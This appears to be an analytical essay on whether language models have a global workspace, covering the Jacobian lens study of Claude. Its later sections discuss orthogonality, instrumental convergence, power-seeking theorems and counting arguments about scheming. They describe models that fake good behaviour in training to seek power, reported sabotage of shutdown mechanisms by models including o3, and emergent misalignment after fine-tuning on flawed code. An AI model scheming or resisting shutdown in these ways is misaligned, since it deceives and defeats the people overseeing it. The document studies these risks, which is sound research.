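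Now the network has to name a picture of a cat while pressing the key for the spoken word "dog". The picture activates the "cat" unit, the word activates the "dog" unit, and both units send signals to both responses. Nothing in the shared layer shows which animal to name and which key to press. The network can avoid this confusion by processing the picture first and then the word, which is serial control. With a separate layer for each task, it could do both at once, but it would have to learn eight sets of connections from 8,000 examples. The difference grows quickly with more kinds of input and response. With ten of each, a shared layer needs only 20 sets of connections, compared with 200 for separate layers.

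On Musslick and Cohen's account, practice can remove the limit for a particular pair of tasks by building separate routes for them. In 1972, Alan Allport and colleagues found that skilled pianists could play from unfamiliar sheet music while repeating speech they heard through headphones. This would be hard to explain if all tasks passed through a single bottleneck. But the account needs a way to measure how much two tasks' representations overlap that doesn't rely on how badly the tasks interfere. Otherwise, a researcher could explain any interference by assuming a shared representation.

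### The global workspace

Sharing is also central to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. On this theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that work in parallel and largely in isolation. Information that enters a common workspace becomes available to all of them at once. Once the sight of a snake enters the workspace, for example, a person can name the snake, remember it and plan a way round it. The theory is mainly about conscious access, meaning which information people can report and use deliberately.

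In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache describe the version of global workspace theory they developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux, in which neurons with long fibres broadcast the workspace's contents widely across the brain. The workspace has a limited capacity, so dealing with one thing can delay the perception of another by hundreds of milliseconds. Information enters it through "ignition", a sudden jump in activity about a quarter of a second after a stimulus appears. Activity from a weaker stimulus dies away instead of spreading. If an experimenter repeatedly shows the same stimulus at the threshold, it produces ignition only some of the time, with few responses in between.

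### The Jacobian lens

Transformers have no component designed as a workspace. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for a workspace inside Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. People can usually put the contents of their workspace into words, so they searched for internal states that make a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later.

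Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts with h<sub>ℓ,t</sub>, the list of numbers at layer ℓ for token t. For each layer, they calculated

J<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂h<sub>final,t′</sub> / ∂h<sub>ℓ,t</sub>

over 1,000 prompts, all tokens t, and all tokens t′ at or after t. The derivative measures how much a small change at layer ℓ would alter the final layer's numbers for the same token or a later one. The lens then turns any internal state into a ranking of words:

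lens(h<sub>ℓ</sub>) = softmax[W<sub>U</sub> norm(J<sub>ℓ</sub>h<sub>ℓ</sub>)]

where "norm" rescales the numbers, W<sub>U</sub> is the table the model itself uses to convert its final numbers into a score for every token, and softmax converts the scores into proportions that add up to 1.

Averaging across contexts separates states that generally make the model more likely to output a word from states that do so in only one context. For instance, strengthening pattern A might raise the score of "spider" by 2 in every context, while strengthening pattern B raises it by 50 in one context out of 1,000 and has no effect in the others. The average increases are 2 and 0.05, so the lens associates "spider" with A.

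This gives each token a direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector. The J-space consists of the states that can be made by adding positive amounts of a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25. Without this limit, the J-space might include almost any state, because the vocabulary contains more tokens than a state contains numbers. The J-space part of a state never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity.

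### Five tests of what the J-space does

The contents of a workspace should be available for report. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of a sport and then name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. They replaced the "Soccer" vector with an equal amount of "Rugby", and the model said "Rugby". The method partly guarantees this result, since the lens picks out states that influence words. In a stricter test, they divided the model's own representation of a concept into its J-space part, about 6% or 7% of the variation, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally large swap of the remainder.

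People can also choose to hold something in mind. The researchers told the model to work out 3<sup>2</sup> − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven", although the model wrote only the sentence. When they told the model to ignore a topic, the topic appeared in the lens less often than when they told the model to concentrate on it, but more often than when they didn't mention it.

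To test reasoning, they used questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider", and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer did, so the model seems to have used the concept to work out the answer, rather than reading "6" directly from the vector for "ant".

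If the J-space broadcasts its contents, changing one item there should affect answers to many kinds of question. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. The evidence for broadcast was much weaker with other topics. Swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of the 48 with numbers. Overall, they succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, which rose to 101 when the strength of the change was doubled. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them there in a way the lens can't detect.

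Routine processing should also not need a workspace. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped the amounts of "Spanish" and "French" in its internal state as it read a question about the passage. When asked to name the language, the model now answered French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and it still detected a French sentence inserted among the Spanish ones. The results were similar across eight passages. So the model must also hold information about the language in another form, which it uses to continue the text.

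Line lengths gave a similar result. To continue a text with lines of a fixed width, the model has to keep track of how many characters it has written. No numbers appeared in the lens while it did this, but they did when the researchers asked how long a line was. Replacing those numbers, which were in the forties, with numbers in the sixties changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. The same replacement did not affect where the model broke its lines.

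### Removing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every token, over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was about to say, to disrupt its thinking without directly preventing it from answering. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The model could still judge sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find information in a passage, but its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on mathematical problems fell much less when it wrote out its working, probably because the text then held the intermediate results.

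The researchers describe the tasks that survive without the J-space as "automatic", but they can't predict which tasks will need it. They also suggest that an automatic task could be defined as one that survives without the J-space, which would make the claim that automatic tasks don't need it true by definition. A better test would classify new tasks before the experiment, perhaps by how often similar examples appear in the training data.

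The J-space behaves like a workspace only in the middle of the network, from about 38% to 92% of the way through its layers. In earlier layers, the lens shows little that makes sense, and in later layers it mostly shows the next word. The response that J-lens vectors produce in the next layer peaks in the middle layers, at about ten times the response to random directions. A small group of attention heads also seems to specialise in carrying J-space contents from token to token. Disabling these heads, which make up 1% of those in the middle layers, reduced the rate at which the model could report an inserted concept from 54% to 9%. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads didn't reduce it.

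### How many things fit in the J-space?

About 25 J-lens vectors are active at once in a typical state. Beyond that number, adding another vector improves a description of the state no more than adding a random direction does. The state may hold fewer than 25 separate ideas, since related words can appear together. After the model had read only the word "shark", the lens also showed "whale", "fish" and "submarine".

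Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those it had read were visible in the lens at any comma, and one or two at any single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, nearly the whole list became visible after the first few words, including words the model hadn't reached. The model apparently represented the category through many of its members. If the list then switched to another category, the old words disappeared within a few tokens.

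Some pairs of tasks interfered with each other when the model did them at once. While copying a sentence, the model could represent both citrus fruits and farm animals, often at the same token. A concept and an arithmetic problem seldom shared a token: when one was visible, the other was too in only 9% of cases, compared with 29% in a control that took the two from separate prompts. The answer to the problem appeared somewhere in 95% of trials when the model did only the arithmetic, and in 72% when it also had a concept to represent.

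The researchers looked for ignition by blending the inputs for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit…". In the early layers, the internal state changed smoothly as the blend changed. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it was usually close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. With the most ambiguous blends, the states formed two clusters, much as human responses do at the threshold. Activity outside the J-space eventually did the same, but somewhat later and less sharply. The model therefore settles on one interpretation, but this isn't unique to the supposed workspace.

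### How strong is the case for a workspace?

Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark and see close parallels with the human workspace in reportability, selectivity, broadcast and flexible use. They first objected that the researchers hadn't demonstrated ignition, and proposed experiments with ambiguous inputs and simultaneous tasks. After seeing the new results, they accepted that the J-space has limited capacity, but described the interference as moderate and said it was still unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

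They see recurrence as a key difference between brains and transformers. Loops between brain regions can keep a thought active without further input, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers only once for each token. They acknowledge that successive layers may serve some of the same functions as repeated cycles, and that the model can continue a line of thought by reading what it has written. Those tokens carry far less information than the internal states that produced them.

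Dehaene and Naccache helped to create the theory, so they might be expected to welcome a new example of it. Their most useful contribution is suggesting tests that could have failed. One was based on the idea that people need conscious access to override an automatic response. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a sentence that mentioned croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name either the country or a different one. After they removed "France" from the early workspace layers, the model could still name France when asked, but it was about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country.

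Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), distinguish three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that a model has some representations that it can report and use flexibly. The second is that these representations form a single stream, with common mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that this stream connects specialised modules, as global workspace theory requires. They find the evidence strong for the first claim and suggestive for the second. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the rest of the model consists of separate modules, and that they don't know what causes information to enter the J-space.

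The method may also make the J-space look more unified than it is. The lens searches for directions with large effects on future words, so it will tend to find them even if they work through unrelated mechanisms. Butlin and colleagues also doubt the estimates of capacity, because the lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. If a model represented the concept of a sheepdog, the lens might show "sheep" and "dog", or nothing recognisable. The estimates could therefore be too high or too low.

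Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models. Neel Nanda, who leads a language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Anthropic has released its code, so other researchers can check whether the pattern holds in models of different sizes and designs. None of this settles whether a language model has subjective experience.

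### Do people and models have limits for the same reason?

Some limits in language models come from retrieval. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), Chupei Wang and Jiaqiu Sun gave models a series of updates to the same items and asked for the latest value of each. For example, a model might read that a patient's blood pressure was 120, then 128, then 125. The models answered with an old value more often as the number of old values grew, and telling them to ignore the earlier values helped little.

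The attention formula suggests how old values can interfere with retrieving the latest one. If the latest value scores 2 and every old value scores 0, the latest gets 88% of the weight when there is one old value, 42% with ten, and 7% with 100. People have a similar problem when an old phone number comes to mind instead of the new one. In both cases, the agent retrieves memories by their similarity to a cue, and too many memories fit the same cue. This limit on finding the right item could arise however large the workspace was.

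In *LLMs Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* (2025), Jen-tse Huang and colleagues tested whether models can hold on to a choice they haven't written down. They asked models to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked separately whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. If a model had settled on a number, its chances of saying yes to the ten questions should add up to 100%, but for most models they didn't. Gurnee and colleagues found evidence that a model can make such a choice in advance. In seven examples, the answer it later gave was typically already near the top of the lens while it was reading the instruction to keep the answer secret. A model can apparently make a silent choice without reliably using it later.

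The small number of unrelated words in the J-space needs a different explanation, and lack of room is unlikely to be the main one. If a state contains 10,000 numbers and concepts point in random directions, 25 equally strong concepts will typically disturb the reading of another concept by about √(25/10,000), or 5% of its strength. Real concepts overlap more than random directions do, but the state still seems to have room for more than six.

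Musslick and Cohen's account fits the results better. The model uses the same "France" vector to answer questions about capitals, languages and continents, much as the "cat" unit is used for both speech and the keys. The model could hold two concepts at once when it didn't have to do anything with them, but it had trouble when one of its tasks was a calculation. However, nobody has shown that the calculation and the concept interfered because they shared circuits. Researchers could test this by training a model on many examples of the two tasks together. If sharing is the cause, the interference should shrink as separate routes develop, and each task's vectors should have less effect on the other task.

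### A constraint on minds, or a habit learned from text?

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) emphasises that the J-space emerged during training without anyone designing it. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a global workspace may be a universal solution for flexible processing, reached by both evolution and training. But language models learn from text written by people, who already have such a workspace, so the two cases aren't independent.

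Imitation of human text can easily explain some of what the lens shows. When the model failed to keep a forbidden thought out of the J-space, the word "damn" often appeared there, as it might in a story about someone in the same position. Imitation explains the wiring less convincingly, because a novel can describe a character's thoughts but doesn't show which parts of the author's brain could read them. Even without imitation, training would still favor a common format, because it lets a model learn one representation of France instead of a separate one for every kind of question. The J-space was also present before Anthropic trained the model to act as an assistant, so that stage of training can't have created it.

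The limited capacity and the common format may have different origins. People usually write about one subject at a time, so a model can predict their sentences well by representing one subject and dropping it when the next begins. The rapid replacement of animals by colours could be an adaptation to human writing, even if a transformer could easily represent both at once.

The findings are therefore moderate evidence that flexible agents benefit from a shared format, and weak evidence that they need a narrow bottleneck. To test these claims separately, researchers could train transformers on records of simulated machines instead of human text. In some data sets, many different later steps would use the result of one step, and in others only one would. If a shared format appears mainly when results have many uses, human text isn't necessary for it. The researchers could also vary how many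 unrelated machines run at once in each record. If the number of things a model can track at once rises to match, the limit of about six is due more to how people write than to what a mind needs.

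## How much do the constraints tell us about minds not yet built?

Every language model discussed so far learned from human writing, so none of them shows what a mind with a different history would be like. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, reasons about such minds from the size of the space of possible designs. He draws a map on which all humans fit into a tiny dot, because members of a species that reproduces sexually can't differ much in design. He suggests that two AI systems could differ more from each other than a person does from a petunia. He therefore calls it a trick question to ask what "AIs" will do, as though they all belonged to one natural kind.

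Yudkowsky also urges caution because there are so many possible minds. If a mind's design takes up to a trillion bits to specify, there are about two to the power of a trillion designs. Any of them could be a counterexample to a claim that all minds do something, and any could confirm a claim that at least one does. This is a good reason to distrust generalisations that rest on imagining oneself in the mind's place. But the number of designs doesn't matter when an argument covers all of them. For example, no mind can monitor all of its own processes, including the monitoring.

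Yampolskiy also describes human minds as a small part of the set of possible minds, since only about 100 billion people have ever lived and the set is infinite. This compares the people who have existed with every program that anyone could write. One of his proofs that the set is infinite adds a delay of one nanosecond after every step of a design, then two nanoseconds, and so on, counting each version as a different mind. He also counts a software copy of a person as a mind, so the same procedure would produce infinitely many versions of one person. By this count, there are infinitely many human-like minds too, so calling them a small part of the set has no definite meaning without a rule for weighing one infinite set against another.

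### Why size alone predicts nothing

Even in a finite space, a search may rarely find the most common kind of design. For example, an engineer might tune a robot vacuum cleaner that has a 1,000-position dial by starting at a random position and turning the dial towards better cleaning until neither neighbouring position is better. Suppose this search can end at 20 positions, and the robot circles clockwise at 19 of them and anticlockwise at the other. If nearly all starting positions lead to the anticlockwise design, the search will rarely find a clockwise one.

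The 19 clockwise designs are packed together at one end of the dial, and the engineer can reach each of them from only three positions, 57 in all. The other 943 positions lead to the anticlockwise design. So 95% of the finished designs circle clockwise, but the engineer has a 94% chance of ending up with the one that doesn't. If the engineer always started at the crowded end, the result would always be clockwise. In general,

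P(kind K) = Σ<sub>d in K</sub> P(the search ends at design d)

and this equals K's share of the designs only in special cases, such as when the search is equally likely to end at each of them.

Choosing "at random" doesn't remove the problem. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The question has no single answer until we specify how the chord is chosen. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random within the circle.

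In the discussion of that essay, its author considers all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse. Hardly any would give it legs, because most would produce blobs of brain or similar tissue. Yet intelligent land animals commonly have legs, because evolution favoured bodies that could move about. Someone who knew only how few of the sequences produce legs would have confidently and wrongly predicted that these animals lack them.

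### Can any goal go with any level of intelligence?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), doesn't depend on such probabilities. The thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An extremely intelligent agent could therefore have the sole aim of counting the grains of sand on a beach.

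Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an agent that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also considers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover moral truths and act on them. He replies that an agent could plan superbly and still lack whatever else it needs to grasp those truths or be moved by them.

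AIXI, an ideal agent with unlimited computation, makes the orthogonality thesis plausible because its formula stays the same whatever the rewards are for. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, starting with the claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as ideals like AIXI and as physical machines.

But the thesis is about which combinations are possible, and Bostrom says explicitly that it doesn't imply they are easy to build. He separately claims that an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This is reasonable when designers write the goal into the program directly. It is less clear for a trained network, because engineers can't do this and the training data may already contain a great deal about human values.

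How freely goals can vary also depends on the architecture. A programmer can give a conventional Sokoban program a new goal by replacing its test for a finished level, but the trained Sokoban network would probably need more training, as it would for a new rule. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) cites Beren Millidge's argument that completely separating goals from abilities is inefficient, because the agent has to learn and keep information useful only for goals it doesn't have. An agent with limited resources will usually do better by specialising. Orthogonality can therefore be true of the whole space even if training mostly produces agents whose goals and skills developed together.

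### Motives that many goals have in common

Even if final goals can vary so widely, an agent's other motives may be predictable. In 2008, Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve themselves and preserve their goals unless someone specifically counteracted these tendencies. He called them "drives", a word Bostrom dislikes because it suggests an urge. Most people, for example, feel no urge to file a tax return but do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other aims.

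Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. A sand-counting agent has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't finish counting, and a reason to resist having its goal changed to counting shells, because it would then count less sand. This is a functional constraint on motives, comparable to the need for a mind with several goals to be able to interrupt itself. It leaves the final goal open but limits what an agent with that goal can sensibly ignore.

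The constraint has exceptions. An agent might change its own goals to make its promises believable, or because part of a goal takes up more storage than it is worth. Bostrom also notes that if an exact duplicate could carry on, a software agent may have little reason to preserve a particular body or running copy, so preserving its goal would matter more.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that Bostrom's definition conflates the claim that something would help an agent achieve its goals with the claim that the agent will pursue it. The first doesn't imply the second. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument that AI agents will disempower humanity needs a third, much stronger claim, that they would pursue power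 far enough to do so. Bostrom's reasoning supports the first claim well. How far it supports the other two depends on what else the agent values, which Bostrom deliberately leaves out.

### What the theorem on power-seeking proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to put part of this argument on a mathematical footing. They consider an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent knows its situation and follows an optimal policy, meaning one that earns the most reward possible. They define the power of a state s as

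POWER(s) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × average of [V<sub>R</sub>*(s) − R(s)]

where R(s) is the reward for being in the state, V<sub>R</sub>*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can collect from there, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward keeps of its value with each step of delay. The average is over many possible reward functions R. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being permanently shut down has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can either stay put or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, since the agent can take the better of two random rewards.

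The main results concern "most" reward functions, meaning most of the ways to distribute a given set of rewards among the possible outcomes. Suppose a robot can either shut down for good or enter a room and settle in any of three corners, and it cares only about its average reward in the long run. There are 24 ways to distribute rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 among the three corners and the shutdown state. Staying on is best in 18 of them, and shutting down is best in the other six. With 1,000 places to settle instead of three, staying on would be best in 99.9% of the arrangements.

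Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any set of rewards, at least half of the ways of redistributing them among states make it optimal to avoid a given terminal state, provided the agent can settle somewhere else. They also prove that actions which keep more options open tend to be optimal in environments with suitable symmetries. Neither result assumes that the agent has a human-like fear of death.

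The theorem gives each arrangement equal weight, but designers don't choose rewards at random. If an owner wants the robot to switch itself off at night, an engineer will look for one of the six arrangements that favour shutdown. If engineers succeed nine times out of ten, 90% of their robots will shut down, even though 18 of the 24 arrangements favour staying on. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some reward functions may be more likely than others. They also say that their results apply only to optimal policies in finite environments, and that even policies better than any human's are rarely optimal in complicated environments.

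Later work relaxes the assumption of optimality. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to policies that agents learn. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who argue that an agent with a goal that fits its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This is closer to real training, but the result still depends on how likely the agent is to learn each such goal.

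Thorstad raises a different objection. "Power" in the theorem means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wants to save whales could seek it without harming anyone. An agent that wants to keep its options open may even have a reason not to disempower people, because doing so would leave it with fewer others to interact with. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but don't prove it. Their theorem is best read as showing that an agent's willingness to be switched off has to come from something, such as a reward that someone deliberately chose.

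### Counting schemers

A "schemer" is a model that behaves well in training because it expects this to give it power later, which it wants for some other purpose. Joe Carlsmith says in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that much of the case for expecting schemers rests on a counting argument. A model that values good behaviour for its own sake needs a fairly specific goal. A schemer could have almost any goal that extends beyond training, because behaving well now would serve it. More goals therefore lead to scheming than to sincere good behaviour. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which the many ways a model could end up scheming are a reason to take the possibility seriously unless there is some reason to think training avoids it.

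Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. There are 100 million ways to pair two numbers from 0 to 9,999, and 19,999 possible sums. Researchers trained a network on 992 of these pairs, and it learned to add pairs it had never seen. A counting argument would have predicted failure, because the number of functions that give the right answers on those 992 pairs has about 430 million digits, and almost all of these functions fail on the other pairs.

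Training could also have reached the bad functions. In another experiment, researchers deliberately trained networks to do well on their training data and badly on everything else. These networks scored almost perfectly in training but no better than chance on new examples. Their weights were often close to those of networks that worked, yet ordinary training didn't produce them. Belrose and Pope conclude that it is a mistake to treat every outcome as equally likely, and they put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

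Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, and others replied that the essay counts functions when it should count settings of a network's weights, because training adjusts the weights and many settings can produce the same function. In a tiny network with 20 bits of weights, a general rule for addition might use 5 bits and leave 15 free, so 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768, settings would produce it. A memorised table might use 18 bits and leave 2 free, so only four settings would produce each table. Even if there were 1,000 such tables, the rule would have about eight times as many settings as all of them together. Counting settings therefore predicts that the network will learn the rule. Hubinger thinks this kind of counting can still support concern about schemers.

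Carlsmith accepts that his argument isn't rigorous. He replies that the success of trained networks shows that training favours some functions over others, but not that it favours sincere models over schemers. Belrose and Pope suggest that training favours functions whose output changes little when the input changes, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly once it could escape. But a schemer's goal would be the same before and after, so their suggestion counts against schemers if training favours consistent behaviour, but not if it favours consistent goals.

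An experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues shows how much the goal an agent learns can depend on its training data. They trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the levels was enough to correct this. Both goals fitted the original data, and counting them would not have shown which one the agent would learn. Critics of Belrose and Pope point out that this remedy works only because the agent couldn't pretend to have the intended goal. A model that understood its training well enough to scheme could go for the coin in every training level, whatever its actual goal was.

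The disagreement is therefore about what training favours, which counting can't settle. Rejecting the counting argument removes one reason to expect schemers, but it isn't evidence that training avoids them, so it can't justify an estimate as low as 0.1%. Researchers could investigate what training favours by training many models that understand their situation, varying the data and rewards, and recording which goals the models acquire. They would also need to examine the models' internals, because a successful schemer would behave like a sincere model.

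### Training as a niche

Training resembles a niche because it sets requirements that a model has to meet. For today's language models, these requirements come from human-written text, the objective that scores each output, and the developers who decide which models to keep. Predicting human text favours representations of what people know, want and would say next. Rewards for finishing tasks favour whatever finishes them, including unintended shortcuts. Developers favour models that are useful to customers and pass safety tests, which selects for good behaviour and possibly also for problems that the tests miss.

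Bostrom proposed in 2012 that a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motives, which would help us predict what it wants. Language models also inherit something from people, though more weakly, through writing. Thorstad argues that this makes the classic examples of misplaced goals less worrying. An earlier agent, trained to open chests with keys, later collected keys and ignored the chests wherever keys were plentiful. A language model can explain why that would be a mistake. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused on moral grounds. But that was a single informal exchange, and a model's ability to give the right answer is weak evidence of what it would do if it could act.

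Models can also inherit harmful traits from human writing. In the 2025 paper *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o further training on about 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the training requests explained that the flawed code was for a security class. One plausible explanation is that the model had learned from human text that people who secretly sabotage code tend to be malicious in other ways, and the further training led it to adopt that whole character.

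### Familiar characters, unfamiliar individuals

According to the essay *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold that AIs trained with methods like today's will be fundamentally alien, with preferences very different from ours. The essay objects that they support this claim with an analogy to evolution instead of evidence. The preferences and emotion concepts that researchers have found in language models look largely familiar, and so do many of the models' mistakes. This counts against the idea that training is equally likely to produce any mind in the space Yudkowsky describes.

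In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and his colleagues suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. They use the game of twenty questions as an example. A person playing the game chooses an object at the start, and the other player tries to guess it. A chatbot may never settle on an object, so if the user asks it to produce its final answer again, it may name a different one that also fits its earlier answers. The character seems to have had something in mind, but the system could have continued as any of several characters.

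Shanahan went further in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), which asks what time and selfhood could mean for such systems and suggests that the question stretches our language about consciousness to breaking point. An operator can pause a model between two words for a year, and nothing in the text will show the model that time has passed. The operator can also run thousands of copies at once, or return to an earlier point in a conversation and continue it in two different ways. No animal lives like this, so our usual ways of counting individuals don't tell us whether a motive belongs to the model, the running copy or the character.

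These two observations are compatible, because one is about the content of a model's thinking and the other is about how it exists as an individual. Together they make self-preservation harder to predict. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some language models sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut them down mid-task, and that OpenAI's o3 sometimes did so even when told to allow the shutdown. The models could have been protecting their goals, imitating human characters who want to live, or removing an obstacle because training had rewarded them for finishing tasks.

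Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing how an agent responds to two warnings: that it will be stopped but an identical copy will finish its work, and that it will keep running with a different goal. An agent protecting its goal should resist only the change of goal. An agent imitating a human fear of death might resist being stopped despite the copy. An agent that cares only about finishing its current task should accept the shutdown, and also a change of goal that takes effect after the task is done.

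### Which predictions have support?

The firmest predictions follow from limits on communication and computation, so they hold for any training method. A very large mind will do most of its work locally and will almost certainly use shortcuts that sometimes fail. These predictions apply even to minds very unlike human ones, but they allow an enormous variety of designs.

We have good reason to expect capable agents with long-term goals to have information about what their actions will cause, and to be able to recognise when staying in operation would help them. There is much weaker evidence that they will put staying in operation above everything else. Whether they do depends on their other motives, and therefore on their training.

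Models that learn mainly from human writing will probably go on using many human concepts. This prediction is fairly secure for the next few generations of similar models, but less so if developers rely more on simulated worlds and rewards for results. Operators will probably also keep copying models, because they gain so much from it. Copying makes it moderately likely that some agents will consist of many short-lived copies that share weights and a store of notes, an unfamiliar architecture in which no single copy lasts as long as the agent does. The evidence doesn't support a confident prediction about the final goals of such agents, or a precise probability that they will scheme.

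It is also easier to predict which functions a future mind will need than which mechanisms will perform them. Shanahan identified one such function in his 2018 talk, when he said that the neural networks of the time lacked representations with parts they could reuse in new combinations. He was interested in supplying these by combining networks with older symbolic methods. Language models later learned to recombine familiar ideas in new ways, but mostly because researchers trained larger networks on more text, without a separate symbolic component.
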